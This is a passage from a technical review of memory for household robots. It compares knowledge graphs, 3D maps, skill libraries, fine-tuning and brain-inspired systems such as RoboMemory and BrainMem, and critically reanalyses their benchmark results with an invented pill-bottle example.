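Facts about people pose a different problem, because people expect the robot to apply them without being reminded. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduces MEMENTO, a test with 438 episodes in 12 simulated scenes. In the first round, the user gives full instructions, including which cup to move, where to put it and that it is their favourite. In the second round, the task is the same, but the user only asks for "my favourite cup", and there may be a similar cup nearby. The simulated robot has perfect perception and movement, and the software ensures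 that the relevant memory is among the five it retrieves. A lower success rate in the second round therefore comes mostly from how the language model uses those memories.

GPT-4o succeeded in 95% of first-round tasks. In the second round, it succeeded in 85% of tasks that needed one memory and 64% of those that needed two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 94%, 64% and 33%, respectively. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. The models had little trouble identifying a single object, but they had trouble with routines. One user had specified that toys belong on a bench at "playtime", but the robot made a sensible guess and put them on a table in the TV room. Every model did worse when more memories were retrieved, even though the right one was always included.

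The researchers first tried to fix this by having GPT-4o summarise the event records, leaving out the details of each action:

| Model planning the task | Success with full records | Success with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 43.3% | 36.7% |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/30, so the one improvement may come from a single task. The paper attributes the losses to the missing action details, which the smaller models had used as worked examples.

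The second attempt was a knowledge graph of the user's preferences. The user is at the top, with one branch for what objects mean to them and another for routines. The objects, routines and places are below these branches. Further edges record the order of steps in a routine. Every model succeeded more often with this graph, especially on tasks involving routines.

This is weaker evidence for graphs over prose than it looks, because the summaries replaced the full records, while the graph was added to them. A plain list of the same preferences, added to the full records, might have helped just as much, but the main experiments do not include that comparison. MEMENTO also does not test updating, because each second-round task reuses goals from the first round and no preference ever changes. The paper plausibly suggests that adding a mug to somebody's morning routine would take only a small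 change to the graph, but handling a user who stops drinking coffee would be harder.

### Descriptions attached to a 3D map

A 3D map records the positions of objects in metres. *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment* (Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone, 2025) presents DAAAM, an MIT system that combines such a map with a graph and detailed written descriptions. Its main achievement is doing this quickly enough for a moving robot.

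The fast part of the software divides each camera image into segments, tracks each segment from frame to frame and places its shape in the map. A slower part runs in parallel and writes descriptions of the objects. At the end of each short time window, the software finds the smallest number of frames that together show every tracked object, and allows one extra. It then assigns each object to a frame in which it appears large and central. A captioning model describes all the objects in one batch, which is about ten times faster than describing them separately. The software then merges sightings that match in shape and description, and keeps their dated descriptions as a history. It also groups objects into regions, each with its own summary.

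Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone tested DAAAM on the campus questions that Anwar and colleagues wrote for ReMEmbR. They first corrected some of the answers. The original answers to "where" questions gave the robot's position when it saw an object, so the researchers replaced these with the object's position. The recordings lasted up to 36 minutes and covered up to 1.6 km. ConceptGraphs, in the table below, is an earlier 3D object map.

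| System | Questions correct | Position error | Time error | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAAM | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.8 min | 11.6 |
| ReMEmbR, larger captioning model | 46.3% | 55.9 m | 4.1 min | 4.6 |
| ReMEmbR, smaller captioning model | 43.2% | 53.5 m | 2.3 min | 4.9 |
| ConceptGraphs | 29.9% | 111.3 m | – | 0.075 |

The paper's headline gain of 53.6% is relative, and amounts to about 25 percentage points. A June 2026 press release, WebWire's *Could AI tell you where you left your keys?*, describes DAAAM as 21% to 53% more accurate. The 53% does measure accuracy, but the 21% comes from the reductions in position and time errors.

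An average error of 42 metres would be too large for finding a pill bottle at home, although distances in a flat are much shorter than on a campus. Every system in the comparison also received the camera's true position, which a working robot has to estimate. DAAAM's descriptions become available about ten seconds after the robot sees an object, a delay that hardly matters for questions about the previous day.

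Giving the language model cropped images instead of the descriptions raised correct answers to 77.6% but increased the position and time errors. The higher accuracy fits Wang and colleagues' finding that stored frames are more useful than captions.

The main gap for cross-session memory is that each test used one continuous recording, so DAAAM never had to recognise an object that somebody had carried to another room overnight.

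### What each form can express

Lei and colleagues consider exact geometry unnecessary, while Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone call precise spatial reasoning critical for handling objects. These positions are compatible if they concern different parts of the robot. A planner can work with "in the bedroom drawer", but the executor needs the drawer handle's position to within a centimetre or so, which it will usually get from its cameras on arrival.

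The three forms also go out of date in different ways when the invented pill bottle moves:

| Form | Expresses well | Usually leaves out | After the bottle moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Relations that software can follow, such as bottle to drawer to bedroom | Distances and shapes | The old edge stays until an update retrieves it together with the new one |
| 3D map | Position, size and shape | Reasons, habits and ownership | The bottle's shape stays at the old coordinates until the robot looks there again |
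| Plain text | Preferences, exceptions and doubts | Exact positions | The old sentence stays, perhaps in several wordings, until a model notices the contradiction |

Maps are also vulnerable to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong, everything the robot sees is recorded in the wrong place, and the software may register all the furniture as having moved. Text is the easiest format for a resident to read and correct, but software cannot follow links in a sentence as it can in a graph. PHILIA keeps memory in Markdown, a simple text format.

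Many graphs and maps handle time poorly. *GESTO* (2026) notes that 3D scene graphs describe which objects are present and where, but mostly not when anything happened or what people were doing with the objects. In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo and colleagues give the example of asking who dropped the vase, which a robot cannot answer from a record of the current scene.

### What is lost when the old edge goes

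Overwriting an outdated fact is still much better than keeping it. The Chinese technology press article *具身记忆赛道持续升温，长记忆迎来新 SOTA* (邓, 2026) cites DynaMem, a system that revises its map after people move things. On a real robot, DynaMem picked up and placed the moved objects about 70% of the time, more than twice the rate of systems with a fixed map.

But overwriting also discards information. Suppose that on Thursday the invented robot replaces *pill bottle* – is on → *kitchen shelf* with *pill bottle* – is in → *bedroom drawer*. It can now fetch the pills, but it can't tell the resident where they were on Monday, because the graph no longer contains the old location and, in the earlier example, the detailed episodic record had expired as well. If the bottle in the drawer turns out to be an old one with a similar label, the robot no longer has the shelf as a second place to try. It also has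 no evidence that people move the bottle.

Lee, Ju and Kim (2026), in *LT-Mem*, call this loss "temporal amnesia". Their system keeps the history of each object across sessions, and 邓 reports that it won the best paper award at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference. It has three memories, which in the invented household might contain the following on Thursday:

- Live Memory has the current state: the bottle is in the bedroom drawer.
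- Delta Memory has a log of events: the bottle appeared on the kitchen shelf on Monday, and had moved to the drawer by Thursday.
- Meta Memory has statistics: the bottle has moved once, and its volatility score is 0.72.

The log only makes sense if both sightings are of the same bottle. LT-Mem first aligns the maps from all sessions. It then compares each object with candidates from earlier sessions by appearance (45%, the largest weight), position (5%), continuity, movement and possible occlusion. Position has little weight because otherwise an object that had moved would look like a new one. A language model decides only the ambiguous cases, and can answer "match", "new" or "hold".

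The volatility score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how readily an object moves. A language model supplies the first value from the object's name, and every session then updates it:

V_new = aV / (aV + b(1 − V))

In the usual form of this rule, *a* is the probability of the latest event for a volatile object (one that moves often), and *b* is the probability for a stable object (one that rarely moves). Suppose, for illustration, that the bottle's score starts at 0.3, and that a volatile object moves in a given session with probability 0.6 and a stable one with probability 0.1. After one move, the score rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. After a further session without a move, it falls to 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.252) ≈ 0.53.

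Lee and colleagues print a version that instead computes *b* by applying the same function to 1 − V. Taken literally, this would lower the score of any object below 0.5 after a move. But in their example, a robot dog's score rises as it moves, which suggests that the software uses the ordinary form.

The score affects how far an object must shift before the software counts it as moved. Together with the quality of the evidence, it determines whether the software overwrites the stored state, keeps it or records several possible locations. In the last case, the software settles on one location once its confidence has exceeded that of the others by a set margin over consecutive sessions. Until then, the robot uses the most likely one.

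Lee and colleagues tested LT-Mem on phone videos of two laboratories, with ten objects and ten sessions in each. The table gives the F1 score for detecting events and the share of correct answers for each of the two kinds of question.

| Method | Events (F1) | "What happened?" | "How many times?" | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-Mem | 0.91 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 million |
| All images of an object given to a vision-language model | 0.79 | 68% | 33% | 7.1 million |
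| LT-Mem with a fixed movement threshold | 0.62 | 64% | 13% | – |
| LT-Mem without matching across sessions | 0.14 | 12% | 7% | – |

Matching objects across sessions therefore matters most. The counting results are the least impressive, since LT-Mem got two in five questions wrong even with only ten sessions to count over. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that similar-looking objects remain difficult, which would be a problem in a household with two pill bottles. LT-Mem also rejects a whole session if fixed landmarks seem to have shifted by more than 30 cm on average, but no session triggered this safeguard, so the experiments do not show how well it works.

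A graph can also keep history by limiting how long an edge holds. *Advances in 4D Representation* (2025) describes edges with time-restricted properties as one way of extending scene graphs over time. For the pill bottle, the software would mark the shelf edge as ended and add the drawer edge. The daughter moved the bottle on Wednesday, but the robot didn't discover this until Thursday, so ending the shelf edge on Thursday would wrongly place the bottle on the shelf on Wednesday night. It is safer to record that the robot last saw the bottle on the shelf on Monday and first saw it in the drawer on Thursday.

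According to 邓, a Chinese start-up's system called BetaMem handles such gaps by recording an uncertain change as an interval. It also stores separately when a fact held, when the robot observed it and when the software wrote it down. The article, which is very favourable to the company, says the robot treats an old record only as a hint about where to search. This rule fits Gao and colleagues' point about the moved mug. If the invented robot had never seen the open drawer, it would drive to the kitchen shelf on Thursday, find it empty and record that. It would then have to search the flat or ask the resident, because it has only one earlier sighting to go on. A longer history might offer other places to look.

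## Procedural stores: skills, guidelines and trained weights

Suppose the resident tells the invented robot to try the bedroom drawer. The drawer sticks. The robot pulls twice without success, then lifts the handle while pulling, and the drawer opens. Working that out took several minutes, and the resident will want her pills again tomorrow. A procedural store keeps the method, in one or more of four forms:

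| Form | What the invented robot might keep | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Executable code | A function that lifts the handle 1 cm and then pulls | The planner calls it and software runs it |
| Recorded action sequence | Every move of the attempt, with what the robot sensed after each | The planner reads it as a worked example |
| Written guideline | "This drawer sticks. Lift the handle while pulling." | The planner reads it as advice |
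| Changed weights | Nothing readable, only slightly different numbers in a network | The network becomes likelier to lift the handle |

### Recordings, guidelines and code compared

Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, compared recordings with guidelines, though only for software agents. One of their tests was ALFWorld, a household that exists entirely as text. The agent types a command such as "open drawer 2" and reads what happened. The researchers took known-good solutions to training tasks and stored them whole, as short scripts written by a language model, or both. Before each new task, the software retrieved the most similar entries. With GPT-4o, the results were:

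| Memory | Success, development tasks | Success, test tasks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 42% | 23.8 |
| Scripts | 67% | 56% | 18.5 |
| Recordings | 67% | 74% | 16.5 |
| Both | 87% | 78% | 15.0 |

Recordings beat scripts on the test tasks with all three models that Fang and colleagues tried, although their paper concludes that scripts carry over better to new tasks. In their other test, planning trips, every kind of memory lowered GPT-4o's score for meeting hard constraints, from 12.9 to between 5.5 and 9.8, perhaps because the old itineraries had been planned for different constraints.

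Adding code to written guidance can help a lot, depending on the model. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) present RoboSkill, in which a general-purpose model controls a robot arm by writing code. Each saved skill contains written guidance, code, notes on failures and the full recording. On ten simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on the first attempt 15% of the time with the guidance alone and 67.5% of the time with both guidance and code. The success rates of three other models hardly changed, although they all worked faster with the code.

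### From a game to robot arms

The skill library started with Voyager, a 2023 agent that used a language model to play Minecraft. According to *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Voyager received a series of increasingly complex tasks. Whenever it judged that it had completed a new one, the solution became a candidate for a library of code that it could call later.

Lifelong Robot Library Learning (LRLL), from 2024, applied the idea to robot code. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), LRLL stores each instruction with the code that carried it out and code that tests for success. It adds an entry only if the test passes in a simulator. From time to time, it turns recurring code into a new function and rewrites its stored examples to call that function.

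By 2026, several groups had tried skill libraries on physical robots. Xie and colleagues tested robot arms with touch sensors in the gripper on 12 tasks, such as opening a drawer, folding a towel and putting a battery into a remote control. A volunteer judged each trial, which could last up to an hour.

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had their system, RATs, practise in simulation on tasks it set itself before anyone assigned it any. RATs gives higher scores to combinations of objects and skills that it has rarely tried, then multiplies each score by 4r(1 − r), where r is its estimated success rate with the skills required. This factor is highest at r = 0.5, so RATs avoids tasks that look trivial or hopeless. After 50 rounds, the researchers froze the library and copied it to a physical robot.

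| Physical test | Where the skills came from | Successes without them | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSkill, 12 tasks, planner GPT-6 Astra | Earlier runs of the same task | 103 of 120 | 113 of 120 |
| RoboSkill, 6 easier tasks, planner GPT-5.6 Sol | Skills that GPT-6 Astra had written | 4 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| RATs, picking up a cube and placing one in a bowl | Practice in simulation | 24 of 80 | 31 of 80 |

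The increase from 4 to 21 is the most impressive of these results, and it shows that a weaker planner can use what a stronger one has saved. The first row shows a modest gain on tasks that GPT-6 Astra could mostly do already, and it tests only whether a skill helps with the task that produced it. In simulation, a skill from a different task raised GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success from 30% to 44%. With Anthropic's Opus 5, success fell from 60% to 56%, but the model took far less time.

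With GPT-6 Astra, successful attempts to open a drawer took an average of 22.5 minutes without a saved skill and 15.4 minutes with one. Even the shorter time is probably too long for a resident waiting for her pills.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a larger improvement by He and colleagues, whose skill hierarchy raised average task completion on a UR5e arm from 27.5% to 78.75%. *SEAR* (2026) describes another agent that started with an empty library, practised five tasks on a physical robot and scored 35.6 on the same tasks from new starting positions. In the paper's simulated tests, weak models rarely used what they had saved. One of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash, imported library code in only a fifth of its programs for one set of tasks.

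### The life of a skill

A robot's recording of a successful run is long and full of detours. *SPEM* (Zhou, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trims such recordings for software agents. It turns the run into a graph of steps and states, then works backwards from the successful ending, keeping the steps that contributed to it. From the invented morning, it would keep driving to the bedroom, lifting and pulling the handle, grasping the bottle and delivering it. It would drop the trip to the kitchen and the two failed pulls. In ALFWorld, this shortened the average run from 13.4 steps to 6.0.

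Storing complete runs instead lowered success from 70.7% to 63.0%. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, who found that complete recordings did better than scripts. The likely reason is that their recordings were known-good solutions, whereas Zhou and colleagues started from an agent's own runs, including its mistakes. Still, the two failed pulls show why the robot should lift the handle, which is a reason to keep notes on failures, as RoboSkill does.

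Someone or something then has to judge whether the run succeeded. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the benchmark for this, and LRLL could query its simulator, but a home has neither. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service for software agents, sold by their company Zep, that grades the evidence of success. An agent's own report counts as weak evidence, and only successes confirmed by an independent tool, person or outside system can support a new skill. For the invented robot, the resident confirming that she has the right pills would be strong evidence, but the planner's own reading of a camera image would not.

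Robot systems check learned skills in different ways. *SkillComposer* (2026) learns only from programs that have been accepted. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), Teach and Grow tests a skill on situations that were not used to learn it. RATs relies heavily on vision-language models to judge success, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Such checks probably matter, because self-written skills can make performance worse. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark in which curated skills raised software agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. RoboSkill's results show that self-written skills can help, but its researchers built them from successful runs.

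The robot also has to find the right skill when it needs it. Embedding similarity alone does this badly in a large library. In tests by Zhou and colleagues with 2,000 skills, it never ranked a required skill first. A small neural network that also considered the current state and the links between skills did so about half the time. RoboSkill instead shows the planner short descriptions and key images and lets it choose up to three packages.

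Finding a matching procedure does not guarantee a better result. SPEM found one for 85 of 140 ALFWorld tasks when GPT-5.2-Codex was the planner. The published percentages work out to 73 successes in those 85 tasks (86%) and 49 in the other 55 (89%). With the weaker MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 59 of 79 (75%) and 40 of 61 (66%). Because the two groups contain different tasks, these results only tentatively suggest that saved procedures help a weaker planner more. With the stronger model, SPEM mainly saved tokens. It used less than half as many as loading the whole skill library, and succeeded in about three more tasks.

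Fang and colleagues compared three ways of updating a store: adding every run, adding only successful runs, and rewriting an entry after it led to a failure. Rewriting worked best, but a revision can also make a skill worse. A first update of RoboSkill's skills raised success on the six harder physical tasks from 53 to 56 out of 60, but successful runs took about three minutes longer. In simulation, a second update reduced the share of tasks that Opus 5 finished within half an hour from 86% to 74%. Zep's service therefore keeps all earlier versions so that a person can restore them. LYRA, a robot system that learns from human corrections, retests old behaviour after a change.

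Retiring a skill usually means hiding it from the planner. In RATs, a new skill starts as "experimental". Repeated success makes it "verified", which moves it up the search results, and repeated failure makes it "deprecated", which hides it from future plans. To avoid trusting a skill after a few lucky runs, Zep's service scores it by the lower bound of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate. For n successes without a failure, this bound equals n / (n + 3.84), so three successes in three runs give 0.44 and thirty in thirty give 0.89.

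### When the executor is unreliable

A robot's success rate depends on both the procedure and the executor. Xie and colleagues point out that software usually gives an agent fairly reliable feedback, whereas a command to a robot may not have the intended physical effect. A run's success or failure therefore doesn't show whether the procedure was right.

Suppose the invented procedure for fetching the pills is correct, but the executor completes it only 60% of the time, because the bottle sometimes slips. The correct procedure then fails in 40% of runs. Suppose also that a wrong procedure, such as pulling the drawer without lifting, succeeds 20% of the time, on days when the drawer happens not to stick. If the robot initially considers both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that its procedure is the correct one. After one failure, this is

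(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 33%

The same calculation for other results gives:

| What the robot has seen | Probability that the procedure is correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One failure | 33% |
| Two failures | 20% |
| One success | 75% |
| Six successes and four failures | 98% |

It takes about ten runs, not one or two, to tell whether a procedure is correct. If the resident takes her pills once a day, that means ten days. In that time, a simple rule such as "retire a skill after two failures in a row" would often retire a correct procedure. With a 40% failure rate, a correct procedure has a 71% chance of failing twice in a row within its first ten uses.

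The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the gripper pads have worn smooth, for example, the robot may fail ten times in a row even though the procedure is good.

The physical experiments have the same problem. With RoboSkill's saved skill for pulling a string out of a needle's eye, successes fell from seven in ten trials to five. The skill may have been bad, but with so few trials, a difference this small could easily be chance.

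More detailed feedback is more useful than additional counts. RATs checks each step as well as the final result, and a separate model diagnoses what went wrong. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a robot failed to grasp a packet of cream cheese. The agent identified the table height as a possible error, lowered the gripper until it made contact, and measured about 0.446 m. It could then correct the height and keep the rest of its method. In the invented household, if the camera shows the bottle slipping out of the gripper, the executor is probably at fault. If the drawer is empty, the stored location is wrong, but the procedure for opening the drawer may still be correct.

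Without that detail, a robot may store the wrong lesson. RoboMemory's note to stop returning to places without the banana came from one failed search. It would be bad advice in a home where someone might put a banana in one of those places the next day.

### Why a skill needs stricter checks than a fact

The planner can treat a retrieved entry such as "the pill bottle is in the bedroom drawer" as evidence. It can compare the entry with the camera image, notice that it is three days old, or ask the resident. A skill retrieved as code is instead an action that the planner can call, possibly after reading only a name and a short description, and the movements inside then run as written. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may replay a skill distilled from one success in a situation it no longer fits.

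The difference is one of degree, since a false fact can also send a robot to the wrong room, and a written guideline is still something the planner can weigh. But a skill contains more that can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues define it as four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that chooses the actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface, meaning the name, inputs and outputs through which other software calls the skill. For the invented drawer skill, C might require that the drawer is closed and nobody's hand is near it. T should end the attempt when the drawer is open or the pulling force passes a limit. One success gives some evidence that π works but almost none that C and T are right, because the robot has not yet met a case in which it should refuse or give up.

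Chalef and colleagues set similar requirements for their software skills. Each step must cite events from successful runs, and failed runs can support only a warning. If a skill rests on a single success, it must not contain details specific to that occasion, and its stated use must be limited to the tools and environments of that run. A skill that conflicts with new evidence is excluded from search until the conflict is resolved. The operator can require human approval for skills that use particular tools.

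Zep's service adds new skills automatically by default, because waiting for a person to approve them would delay their use. This is reasonable for many office tasks, where an operator can often reverse a mistake, but harder to defend for a robot arm handling someone's medicine. It would be safer to test the new skill in simulation first, and then on an empty medicine bottle with someone watching.

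### Putting experience into the weights

Code and guidelines can direct a robot to grasp more gently, but they can use only the control functions it already has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits RATs in delicate manipulation. Improving the executor itself often means fine-tuning it, which changes its weights by continuing its training on new examples.

The robot's software first logs what the cameras and sensors recorded during deployment, the instruction, and the action the robot took. People or programs then select the runs worth imitating, and may add corrections in which a person took over the controls. In the simplest method, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

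L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(a | o, g)

Here o is what the robot sensed, g is the instruction, a is the recorded action, and p_θ is the probability the network assigns to that action. The sum runs over all selected moments. If the network assigns "lift while pulling" a probability of 0.2, that moment contributes −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the contribution falls to 0.22. Engineers would then test the new weights, ideally on old tasks as well as the new one, before loading them onto the robot.

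*When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that a trained policy can cope with variations in appearance and movement that a programmer would otherwise have to list case by case. However, the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out that a code library can improve without such training. Chalef and colleagues add that fine-tuning ties what is learned to one model, is hard to inspect or undo, and must be repeated whenever the process changes.

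They also report that, in ALFWorld, skills compiled from a small model's runs brought gains similar to or larger than those another group had published for repeated fine-tuning. However, they were evaluating their own product, and in ALFWorld a valid command to pick up an object succeeds. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether written skills can replace training for a robot whose grip can fail.

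Fine-tuning also mixes lessons that a designer may want to keep separate. In the pill bottle example, training on thirty successful trips to the kitchen shelf would help the robot grasp the bottle, but it would also teach the robot to look for it on that shelf, which would be wrong after Wednesday. Deleting the recordings later would not remove either lesson from the weights. One way to limit the problem is to fine-tune only the executor, on short instructions such as "grasp the bottle", and keep the bottle's location in a store that the robot can update after a single sighting.

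## Brain-inspired systems that combine the stores

To fetch the pills reliably, a robot needs a record of where it has looked, the fact that the bottle is in the drawer, and a method for opening the drawer. Some research groups have built systems modelled on the human brain that combine several of these stores. One is RoboMemory, whose knowledge graph was described earlier, and a newer one is BrainMem, which was tested on the same benchmark.

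### How RoboMemory works

Lei and colleagues match each stage of their software to a brain region:

| Brain region | Role the paper gives it | Part of RoboMemory |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Integrates input from the senses | Two models that turn camera images into text |
| Hippocampus | Consolidates experience into long-term storage | Four memory modules |
| Prefrontal cortex | Plans, using retrieved memories | A planner and a critic |
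| Cerebellum | Coordinates movement | A VLA for the arms and navigation software for the wheels |

After every action, one of the two image models writes a short description of what just happened, while the other writes search queries for the memory. The description then goes to the four memory modules:

- Temporal memory lists the latest steps. When the list is full, a model condenses the oldest entries into one, which gradually loses detail.
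- Spatial memory is the graph of objects and places.
- Episodic memory records whole attempts at tasks, with the actions and their outcomes.
- Semantic memory stores facts and lessons as sentences.

RoboMemory's four modules update in parallel. In a test on ten tasks of about 50 steps each, updating all four took about as long as updating the temporal memory alone. Temporal and spatial memory serve the current task, so only the episodic and semantic modules count as cross-session memory. RoboMemory has no skill library. Lei and colleagues argue that reusable code is hard to collect when the executor may fail to carry it out.

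The planner and the critic are the same vision-language model with different prompts. The planner writes a sequence of steps, and before each step the critic checks whether that step still makes sense. In the invented household, the plan might be to drive to the kitchen shelf, pick up the pill bottle and take it to the resident. If the robot finds the shelf empty, the critic should reject the second step and ask for a new plan.

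In an earlier design, the critic also checked the first step, so a critic that rejected everything could stop the robot from ever moving. RoboMemory therefore carries out the first step of every plan unchecked. This keeps the robot moving, but if the critic keeps rejecting the second step, the robot acts only on steps the critic has never reviewed.

### What RoboMemory's memory contributes

Lei and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks from EmbodiedBench, a collection of simulated tests for robot planners. Half came from EB-ALFRED, which has household chores such as heating and cleaning things, and half from EB-Habitat, which mainly involves finding and moving objects. The simulators carry out commands such as "pick up the apple" themselves, so these tests don't use the physical executor. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

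| System | EB-ALFRED, basic | EB-ALFRED, long | EB-Habitat, basic | EB-Habitat, long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B alone | 50 | 34 | 74 | 18 | 44.0 |
| The same model with RoboMemory | 68 | 66 | 86 | 62 | 70.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 72 | 52 | 96 | 58 | 69.5 |

The improvement over the base model is large, especially on long tasks. The lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only two tasks out of 200, and the system attempted each task once.

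The 26.5-point gain between the first two rows combines the effects of memory and other changes. The scores for models working alone come from the original EmbodiedBench paper, where the model picked each action from a list of every possible one. Lei and colleagues rewrote this interface so that the model names an action and an object separately, and they added the critic.

Their ablation study, which removes one part at a time, is better evidence about memory. It used the 100 EB-ALFRED tasks:

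| Part removed | All tasks | Basic | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 68% | 66% |
| Critic | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| Spatial memory | 47% | 52% | 42% |
| Episodic memory | 62% | 68% | 56% |
| Semantic memory | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| Episodic and semantic memory | 57% | 66% | 48% |

Removing the two modules whose contents can outlast a task lowered the score by 10 points, compared with 20 for removing the spatial graph and 12 for removing the critic. Almost all of the 10-point drop came from the long tasks, since RoboMemory completed only one fewer of the 50 basic tasks without the two modules. Its advantage in simulation therefore comes more from keeping track of the current task than from remembering earlier ones.

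The physical experiment tested long-term memory more directly. A two-armed robot on wheels attempted 15 tasks in a laboratory kitchen, then attempted the same 15 again with its long-term memory intact. It completed four the first time (26.67%) and seven the second (46.67%). If those 11 successes had been distributed at random across the 30 attempts, the second round would have had seven or more about 22% of the time. Lei and colleagues do not report second attempts with the memory cleared, which would have been a more informative comparison.

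One of their examples shows how the memory can help. The robot had to put a banana in the oven, and on its first attempt it circled between three places without ever visiting the kitchen counter, where the banana was. The episodic memory recorded where it had searched. On the second attempt, the planner used this record to identify the counter as unsearched, and the robot went there and completed the task. This is useful in a kitchen where objects stay in place, but the experiment did not test what happens when somebody moves the banana between attempts.

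Correct memories did not always lead to correct actions. In one simulated task, the robot had to put two CDs in a drawer. Its memory clearly showed that the second CD was already there, but the planner kept picking that CD up until it ran out of steps. Planning errors like this were the most common type in the researchers' analysis of failed tasks.

### How BrainMem learns from success and failure

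*BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three memories and tests it only in simulation. The system's working memory contains the last five steps of the current task. For each step, it records the action, whether it worked, what the robot was holding, and the place and time. The software also adds warnings about impossible actions, such as washing something the robot has not picked up.

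The episodic memory consists of two graphs that grow from task to task. In the trajectory graph, the vertices are situations and the edges are actions, each marked as a success or a failure. For example, the action "put down" leads from "holding the fork, in front of the sink" to "fork in the sink". When a situation recurs in a later task, the software reuses the existing vertex, so the graph accumulates a record of what has worked there. The spatial graph records which objects each room contains and what they are on, in or near.

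The semantic memory contains guidelines. After each task, a separate language model reads the log and extracts the decisions that mattered in a success, or the likely cause of a failure and anything to avoid next time. One resulting guideline is to put an object in the sink before turning on the tap.

When the agent fails a task, it also retries, guided by feedback from the simulator, until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Only the first attempt counts towards the score, but the retries give the agent more experience to build its memory from. Retries are easy to run in a simulator, but in a home the robot might drop another bottle each time.

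### The usefulness score

BrainMem gives each guideline a usefulness score to decide which ones to keep. If the robot has used a guideline n times and succeeded s times, the score is

utility = 0.7 · (s / n) + 0.3 · min(s / 10, 1)

The second term gives a higher score to guidelines with a longer record, up to ten successes. The paper's main text describes the score as decaying over time, but this formula, from its supplement, contains no measure of time. Under the formula as written, a guideline the robot has not used for a year keeps its old score.

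Suppose that the invented robot has the guideline "for the pills, go to the kitchen shelf", which has worked 20 times out of 20 when the daughter moves the bottle. Every morning after that, the robot tries the shelf, fails, then succeeds at the bedroom drawer and credits a new guideline:

| Mornings since the move | Score of "kitchen shelf" | Score of "bedroom drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
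| 3 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The outdated guideline ranks first for five mornings. BrainMem also won't delete it during that time, because it keeps guidelines with at least five successes and a success rate of at least 80%. A score that gave more weight to recent outcomes would adjust sooner. The formula suits general advice about sinks and taps better than advice that depends on where people leave their belongings.

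### BrainMem's results

Ma and colleagues tested BrainMem with three proprietary models on four parts of EmbodiedBench. Each cell shows the success rate without and with BrainMem.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3% → 75.0% | 64.0% → 74.7% | 62.3% → 75.3% |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0% → 63.3% | 68.0% → 73.0% | 56.3% → 64.3% |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7% → 71.0% | 44.7% → 63.3% | 24.3% → 61.0% |
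| EB-Manipulation | 28.9% → 46.9% | 25.4% → 43.1% | 21.1% → 38.6% |

All 12 scores improved, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o completed 56 more of the 300 tasks in EB-ALFRED and only 13 more of the 300 in EB-Habitat.

The prompt may explain part of that difference. BrainMem's planner prompt for EB-ALFRED includes a routine for cleaning tasks: pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and off, and pick the object up again. The researchers supplied this routine, and it overlaps with several of the guidelines the system is supposed to have learned. It would not help in EB-Habitat, where the robot cannot turn anything on, according to Lei and colleagues' list of commands.

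An ablation with GPT-4o adds the parts one by one. Of the 50 basic EB-ALFRED tasks, GPT-4o completed 32 without memory, 34 with working memory, 35 after the episodic graphs were added, 38 with guidelines as well, and 41 with a feedback mechanism on top. Most of the gain came from parts that learn across tasks, although each part added only one to three tasks. According to the caption, the results are averages over all six sets of EB-ALFRED tasks, but they match the basic set alone, as the paper's text indicates.

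However, the full system completed six fewer tasks without its consistency warnings, which come from a simple check for impossible actions. It completed two fewer without the trajectory graph and one fewer without the spatial graph, so the check apparently mattered more than either graph.

BrainMem also beat RoboMemory with the same base model, averaging 75.0% to RoboMemory's 70.5% on the same 200 tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to learning from failures, and describe RoboMemory as largely focused on successful runs. But RoboMemory's episodic memory also records failed attempts, and one of these helped in the banana example. BrainMem used about 40% more tokens in total on EB-ALFRED than a planner without memory.

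### Results with a newer model

The base models in both papers date from 2024 and early 2025. A stronger planner might need less help, or it might make better use of what it retrieves.

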